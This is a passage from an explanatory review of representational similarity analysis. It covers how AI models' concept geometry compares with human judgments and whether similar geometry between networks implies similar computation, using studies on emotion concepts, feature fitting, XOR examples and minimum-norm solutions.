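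The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 were also better than the space from human similarity ratings at predicting how people sorted rocks into geological categories. The human space was noisy because most pairs had only one or two ratings, and a model's ratings can be closer to the average person's view than a small sample of people's ratings is. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models' perception is more human than people's.

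### Emotion concepts, valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to intense. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations with human ratings on both scales. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

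Sofroniew and colleagues then calculated the principal components of the 171 patterns. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study, positions along the first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and positions along the second with arousal at 0.66. They call this unsurprising because they expect simple word embeddings might show a similar structure.

This comparison uses activations, but along two axes rather than between complete RDMs. The two components account for only 41% of the variance among the emotion patterns. Fear and anger, for instance, are both unpleasant and intense, so agreement on valence and arousal is weak evidence that the model separates them as people do. A stricter test would correlate the model's RDM for the 45 emotions with an RDM from human similarity judgments. Jeong's study of small language models used complete emotion RDMs, but only to compare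 models with each other.

### Fitting a model's features to human judgments

A network may contain the features that people use but give them different weight. Suppose one unit responds to food and another to redness, and three objects evoke these patterns:

- strawberry: (1, 2)
- banana: (1, 0)
- fire engine: (0, 2)

The inner product is 1 for strawberry and banana, 4 for strawberry and fire engine, and 0 for banana and fire engine, so the banana is the odd one out. Multiplying the food unit by 3 raises the inner product for strawberry and banana to 9 and leaves the others unchanged. The fire engine is then the odd one out, which is probably the answer most people would give.

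Researchers can learn such weights from human judgments. If *X* is the table of activation patterns, the original similarities are *XX*ᵀ. Fitting replaces *X* with *XW*, where *W* is a matrix of weights, so the similarities become *XWW*ᵀ*X*ᵀ. A diagonal *W* only changes the importance of each unit, while a full *W* can also mix units. For a layer of 2,048 units, a full *W* has about 4.2 million weights, almost as many as there are THINGS judgments.

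*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) applied this to image networks. Fitting substantially improved the networks' predictions of human odd-one-out choices. Training data and training objective strongly affected how well a network matched people, while architecture and size had little effect. Of the two best networks after fitting, one had been trained to match images with text and the other to classify images.

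That near tie raises the question of whether the score after fitting can still identify the network most like people. Avitan and Golan tested this with simulations in which they knew the right answer:

1. Fit each of 20 image networks to about 4.5 million human judgments with a full *W*.
2. Adjust the randomness of each fitted network's choices to match the 67.8% consistency of people.
3. Use one of the fitted networks to generate artificial judgments.
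4. Fit all 20 original networks to these judgments from scratch, and test their predictions on new images.
5. Check whether the network that generated the judgments predicts them best.

The network that generated the judgments ranked first less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgments, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, and one version of CLIP repeatedly ranked first when another network had generated the data.

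Fitting moves every network's geometry toward the human one, which erases many of the differences that distinguish the networks. The networks whose geometry changed the most were the hardest to identify. Simple overfitting doesn't explain the difficulty, because the tests used new images. Giving every network the same number of features, and therefore weights, didn't make the networks easier to identify.

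Less flexible fitting identified the correct network more reliably but predicted human choices less well. Scores without fitting are better for testing whether a network already has human-like geometry, and scores after fitting are better for testing whether such geometry can be extracted from its features. A high score after fitting gives much less information about how the network arranges concepts on its own.

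The simulations covered only one task, and the exact rates depend on which networks are compared. Comparisons with human data are harder in one respect, because none of the candidates is the true model of human perception. Choosing stimuli that make the candidate models disagree can help. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared such stimuli with randomly chosen ones. In simulations, the selected stimuli identified the correct model more often for all three kinds of stimuli tested.

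### Where models and people still differ

The clearest gap between language models and people concerns how things look and feel and how people move with them. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues, compares models' and people's feature ratings for about 4,442 words. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on features such as emotion but less well on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5, which the study links to GPT-4's training on images.

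Activations show a similar gap. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from Llama 3 70B to predict human judgments and found that the two diverged on visually grounded dimensions. Part of this gap may come from the stimuli, because people judged photographs in THINGS and the language model had only text. For example, people could see that a particular apple was green, which can't be inferred from the word "apple".

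Networks may also match human concepts less well for living and social things. Studdiford and colleagues found lower alignment for animals and food than for furniture and containers. Hong and colleagues compared human feature ratings with those of five language models, including GPT-4.1. They also measured how well each set of ratings explained the similarity between a storyteller's brain activity and that of 22 listeners. The models diverged most from people on animacy, emotion and socialness, although larger models came closer overall.

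The finding on emotion doesn't necessarily contradict the good match that Xu and colleagues found or the valence axis in Claude, because these studies measured different things. A model can order emotion words from unpleasant to pleasant much as people do and still rate the emotional content of ordinary words in a story differently.

People and models can also use different kinds of similarity. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", but "rat" was closer in the activations of every base model in *Cat, Rat, Meow*. Both answers make sense, since rats and cats are both animals and a meow is a sound cats make. Specifying the kind of similarity in the instruction might remove some of these disagreements.

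Finally, models poorly reproduce the pattern of disagreement among people. When people split almost evenly between two words, a model with human-like geometry should place both at nearly the same distance from the anchor. Linhardt and colleagues found only a weak relation between human disagreement and these distances, with correlations below 0.4, and larger models did no better.

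## Whether similar geometry means similar computation

Two networks can both place dog close to cat and far from truck yet process these concepts differently, and networks that work in the same way can have different RDMs. Confounded stimuli are one cause of the first mismatch, but both can occur even with well-chosen conditions and no noise, because networks can represent the same features with very different strengths or reach the same outputs through different internal patterns.

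"Computation" can mean either the mapping from inputs to outputs or the internal steps that produce the outputs. Two networks that always give the same answers may use different steps. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, use the word in the first sense and describe the mapping in terms of the features that matter to the task. In this sense, two networks that correctly report the color and shape of every object compute the same features.

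### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on tasks for which they knew the correct computation. Each network computed two features from a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The other 27 entries were irrelevant. Each feature had its own output, and after training both outputs were correct on every new input.

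Both outputs were linear readouts of the second-to-last layer, so the two features played the same role there. Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly the layer represented each feature by calculating how much of the variance in its activations the feature's value alone could explain. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard feature about 5%, according to the follow-up paper, *Representation Biases*. The network could output the easy feature perfectly from its first two principal components, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

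Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance that feature explained kept growing long afterward. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest of the gap arose because a hard feature can be represented in more ways. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by any pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

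Features that were rare in the training data also explained less variance. But features that were easier to learn weren't always represented more strongly. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections, which let information skip layers, represented shape more strongly than color, although color was easier to learn.

### How unequal variance affects an RDM

The earlier discussion of unequal strength concerned conditions with longer patterns than others. Here, one feature produces larger differences than another across all conditions. Suppose the two features lie along perpendicular directions. The squared distance between two inputs is then

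*d*² = *Ae* + *Bh* + *r*,

where *e* is 1 if the inputs differ on the easy feature and 0 otherwise, *h* is the same for the hard feature, and *r* is the contribution of everything else. *A* and *B* are proportional to the variance that each feature explains, so shares of 50% and 5% mean that *A* = 10*B*. If *B* is 1, differing on the hard feature adds 1 to the squared distance, and differing on the easy feature adds 10.

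The imbalance is even greater in the RDM, because a correlation depends on the variance of the distances, which is proportional to *A*² and *B*². The easy feature therefore contributes 100 times as much variance to the RDM as the hard one. If there are many inputs, the features are balanced and independent, and *r* is about the same for every pair, the network's squared distances have these correlations:

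- With a network that represents only the easy feature: *A*/√(*A*² + *B*²) = 10/√101 = 0.995.
- With a network that represents only the hard feature: *B*/√(*A*² + *B*²) = 1/√101 = 0.10.

*Representation Biases* reports the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that computed both features were very similar, as measured by RSA, to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from networks trained only on the hard one.

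### Same hard function, different geometry

RSA can also make networks that compute the same function look dissimilar. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared them using Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. Two networks that computed the same pair of odd-or-even features were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only simple features. Cosine distance gave similar results.

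A small example shows how this can happen. The function XOR of two inputs, *X* and *Y*, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Lampinen and colleagues mention two ways to build it. One network could have a unit for "*X* or *Y*" and a unit for "*X* and *Y*", and subtract the second from the first. Another could have a unit for "*X* but not *Y*" and a unit for "*Y* but not *X*", and add them. A third network simply copies *X* and *Y* without computing XOR. Their squared distances are:

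| Pair of inputs (*X*, *Y*) | XOR by subtracting | XOR by adding | Copies *X* and *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two XOR networks have a correlation of −1, although they compute the same function. Each has a correlation of 0 with the network that only copies its inputs, so each is more similar to that network than to the other XOR network.

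This creates a problem for noise ceilings based on agreement between individuals, which treat everything the individuals don't share as noise. *Representation Biases* points out that some of it may be an important part of the computation that each individual represents differently. In one simulation, networks trained on several easy tasks matched networks trained on several hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched each other. A model could therefore reach the ceiling without being able to do the hard tasks.

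Changing the measure to weight every direction equally, regardless of variance, might not solve the problem, because most directions in a layer may have no effect on the output. In the two-feature network, only two directions can affect the outputs, so this measure would mostly compare irrelevant activity.

### Identical outputs, conflicting geometry

Picozzi constructed two sets of activations that give exactly the same outputs but have conflicting geometries. There are four inputs, which the table labels with the report's usual concepts for illustration. The output of each network is simply the activation of its first unit:

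| Condition | First network | Second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 6, 1) | (0, 2, 3) | 0 |
| cat | (0, −3, 1) | (0, −1, 3) | 0 |
| car | (−1, −3, −2) | (−1, −1, −6) | −1 |
| truck | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 |

The second network is the same as the first, except that its second unit is divided by 3 and its third is multiplied by 3. From the first network to the second, the cosine similarity between dog and cat changes from −0.88 to 0.61, and the similarity between cat and car changes from 0.59 to −0.87. Across all six pairs, the rank correlation between the two geometries is about −0.24.

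The construction works because the output ignores two of the three units, so they can change without affecting it. Networks with identical outputs can therefore have hidden geometries that aren't even positively correlated. This doesn't mean that the geometries of trained networks usually conflict. In Picozzi's study, the activation RDMs of the language models agreed moderately well.

*Representation Biases* gives a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result, once decrypted, corresponds to a step of the ordinary calculation, but the geometry of the encrypted numbers would reveal almost nothing about that calculation. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, so the need for efficiency may push real networks toward simpler representations.

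### Which solutions fix the geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a simple kind of network has. In a two-layer linear network, the hidden activations for an input *x* are *W*₁*x* and the outputs are *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights. Many pairs of tables fit the training data equally well. Braun and colleagues divided them into four overlapping kinds, according to what else they minimize. Size here means the sum of the squared entries:

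| Kind of solution | What it minimizes besides training error | Does the training data fix the hidden geometry? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The size of the combined map *W*₂*W*₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | The sizes of the hidden activations and *W*₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | The sizes of *W*₁ and *W*₂ | Yes |

For example, suppose a network should map dog from (0, 0) to (0, 0), cat from (1, 0) to (4, 0), and car from (0, 1) to (0, 1). The first layer can multiply the first coordinate by any nonzero *a* and the second by any nonzero *b*, as long as the next layer multiplies the results by 4/*a* and 1/*b*. In the hidden layer, the distance from dog is then |*a*| to cat and |*b*| to car. The network gives the same outputs with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, which puts dog closer to cat, as with *a* = 10 and *b* = 1, which puts dog closer to car.

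The minimum weight-norm solution minimizes *a*² + 16/*a*² + *b*² + 1/*b*², so *a*² = 4 and *b*² = 1. Dog is then closer to car, as in the outputs. The hidden patterns can still be rotated, but the distances between them can't change.

Braun and colleagues showed the freedom of the first two kinds with a task that assigned items to places in a hierarchy. They found a solution with correct outputs in which the hidden patterns for the items formed the outline of an elephant. They then moved networks at random among equally good solutions and compared them using RSA. The scores varied unpredictably whenever one of the networks had a free geometry, whether or not the two networks computed the same function.

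The scores were stable between networks with fixed geometry. But the two kinds of minimum-norm solution usually have different geometries, so networks of different kinds matched only imperfectly, even when they computed the same function. A difference between RDMs may therefore reflect the kind of solution rather than the function.

The results also suggest that a network might have a geometry that reflects its task because robustness to noise in the weights requires it. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the expected error under such noise. Good performance on new data doesn't require this geometry, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs, which all least-squares solutions share.

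The complete analysis applies only to two-layer linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found a similar result in a nonlinear network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden patterns for 1,024 images to resemble a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted labels on the training set. They also altered the RDM while preserving every output exactly, for example by adding units with no connections to the next layer. When they added noise to the weights, networks with extra or rescaled units lost accuracy faster than the original.

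### Decoding and encoding

Two networks can have the same geometry and the same outputs but divide the computation differently among their units. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, distinguish two ways to read a table of activations. Comparing its rows, which is all an RDM does, shows how the conditions are arranged, and this arrangement determines what can be decoded from the layer. Comparing its columns shows which units respond alike, which they treat as the layer's encoding.

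Suppose dog evokes the activations (1, 0) in two units and cat evokes (0, 1), so each unit responds to one animal. Rotating both patterns by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between dog and cat is unchanged, but the second unit now responds equally to both animals and only the first responds differently to them.

Bertram and colleagues tested this distinction by training image networks to recognize handwritten digits. In half of the networks, an extra training objective pushed units with the same preferred digit to respond alike, which sorted the units into specialized groups. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They trained 20 networks of each type and compared both types with the ordinary networks:

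| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with grouped units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes *R*² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how units are organized | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. The last row uses Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes of two clouds of points without matching the points in advance. Here each point is a unit, positioned by its responses.

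The networks with grouped units also had more specialized pathways for each digit and were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2% compared with 31.8%). The difference in accuracy is small, but it shows that networks with nearly identical RSA scores can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. These measures ignore rotation by design, so their insensitivity to units is a problem only when researchers use a high score as evidence that two networks have the same circuits.

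Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that correlation and Euclidean distance pick out different mechanisms in networks and the brain. RSA doesn't determine which distance is relevant to recognizing objects, so a match on either one leaves the mechanism uncertain.

### What geometry does guarantee

The main reply to these criticisms is that geometry determines what a linear readout can extract from a layer. Let *K* be the table of inner products between centered patterns, which can be calculated from the squared Euclidean distances. If *y* lists the correct answer for each condition, a linear decoder with a penalty *λ* on large weights produces the answers

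*K*(*K* + *λI*)⁻¹*y*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The individual activations don't appear in this formula, so two networks with the same distances support exactly the same readouts, however their units are organized. Bertram and colleagues likewise accept that RSA and CKA are informative about what can be read out.

A feature's strength also affects the decoder's answers. For the four combinations of the easy and hard features, with *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *λ* = 1, the answers are 10/11, or 91%, of the correct size for the easy feature and only 50% for the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues found a related effect when they trained new classifiers on a network's activations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Unequal variance can therefore affect which features later learning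 uses.

This guarantee requires the distances to be the same, so a high correlation isn't enough. The network with both features had a correlation of 0.995 with one that represented only the easy feature, yet the hard feature can't be decoded from the second network. The guarantee also covers only what a decoder could extract, which may not be what the next layer uses. The unconnected units that Braun and colleagues added could contain decodable information without affecting any output.

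Another reply is that training limits which solutions real networks reach. Training may favor small weights, and Braun and colleagues note that their results fit the view that gradient descent does so. Their digit network, trained from small initial weights, developed a geometry that reflected the task. Contravariance theory gives different conditions under which hard tasks force networks to align. If such constraints apply, similar geometry is better evidence of similar computation, but researchers need to show that the constraints apply to the networks they are comparing.

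*Representation Biases* offers two explanations for the similarity that researchers often find between systems. The systems may reach similar solutions because they share constraints on learning and efficient computation, or they may all represent the same easy features strongly, whether or not those features matter most. A high RSA score is consistent with either explanation.

### Evidence that could decide a case

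Interventions can show whether a network uses a feature. Lampinen and colleagues studied networks that report both an easy feature and a hard one. For each feature, they took the average difference in activations between inputs with and without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This could reverse the network's answer about the easy feature for every input without affecting any answer about the hard one. It also worked for the hard feature, except that extremely large changes affected answers about the easy one too. The hard feature needed a smaller change because the activations for its two values were closer together. It explained only about 5% of the variance in activations but fully controlled the network's answer about it.

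A researcher could compare two networks by making the corresponding change in each and checking whether it affects the same outputs. If removing the difference between dog and wolf changes the answers of only one network, the other doesn't rely on that difference at that layer, even if the difference appears in its RDM.

Researchers usually choose intervention targets using methods that favor high-variance features, so they may never test low-variance ones. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also overwhelm others that normally contribute to the same output, making the targeted mechanism look like the only one.

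Comparing only conditions that share the dominant feature can reveal weak features that a complete RDM hides. In the two-feature example, *e* is then 0 for every pair, so the squared distance is *Bh* + *r*, and the hard feature is no longer hidden. For animals and vehicles, this means comparing distances among the animals and among the vehicles separately. Two networks might still represent a hard feature differently, as the XOR networks did, so it also helps to test whether the feature can be decoded from each network on new inputs.

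Researchers can check for irrelevant activity by removing directions that have no effect on later layers and recalculating the RDM. If the agreement between two networks drops sharply, much of it came from activity that neither network was using. To claim that the networks have the same internal organization, researchers also need to compare the units, as Bertram and colleagues did.

All these tests depend on knowing which features to look for. *Representation Biases* therefore recommends describing a system's behavior as completely as possible, across varied settings, and then identifying the representations that cause each part of it. This is feasible for a network with two outputs but much harder for a brain or a large language model. For those systems, a researcher can still look for inputs on which the competing explanations predict different behavior, such as the blurred images used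 with the digit networks.
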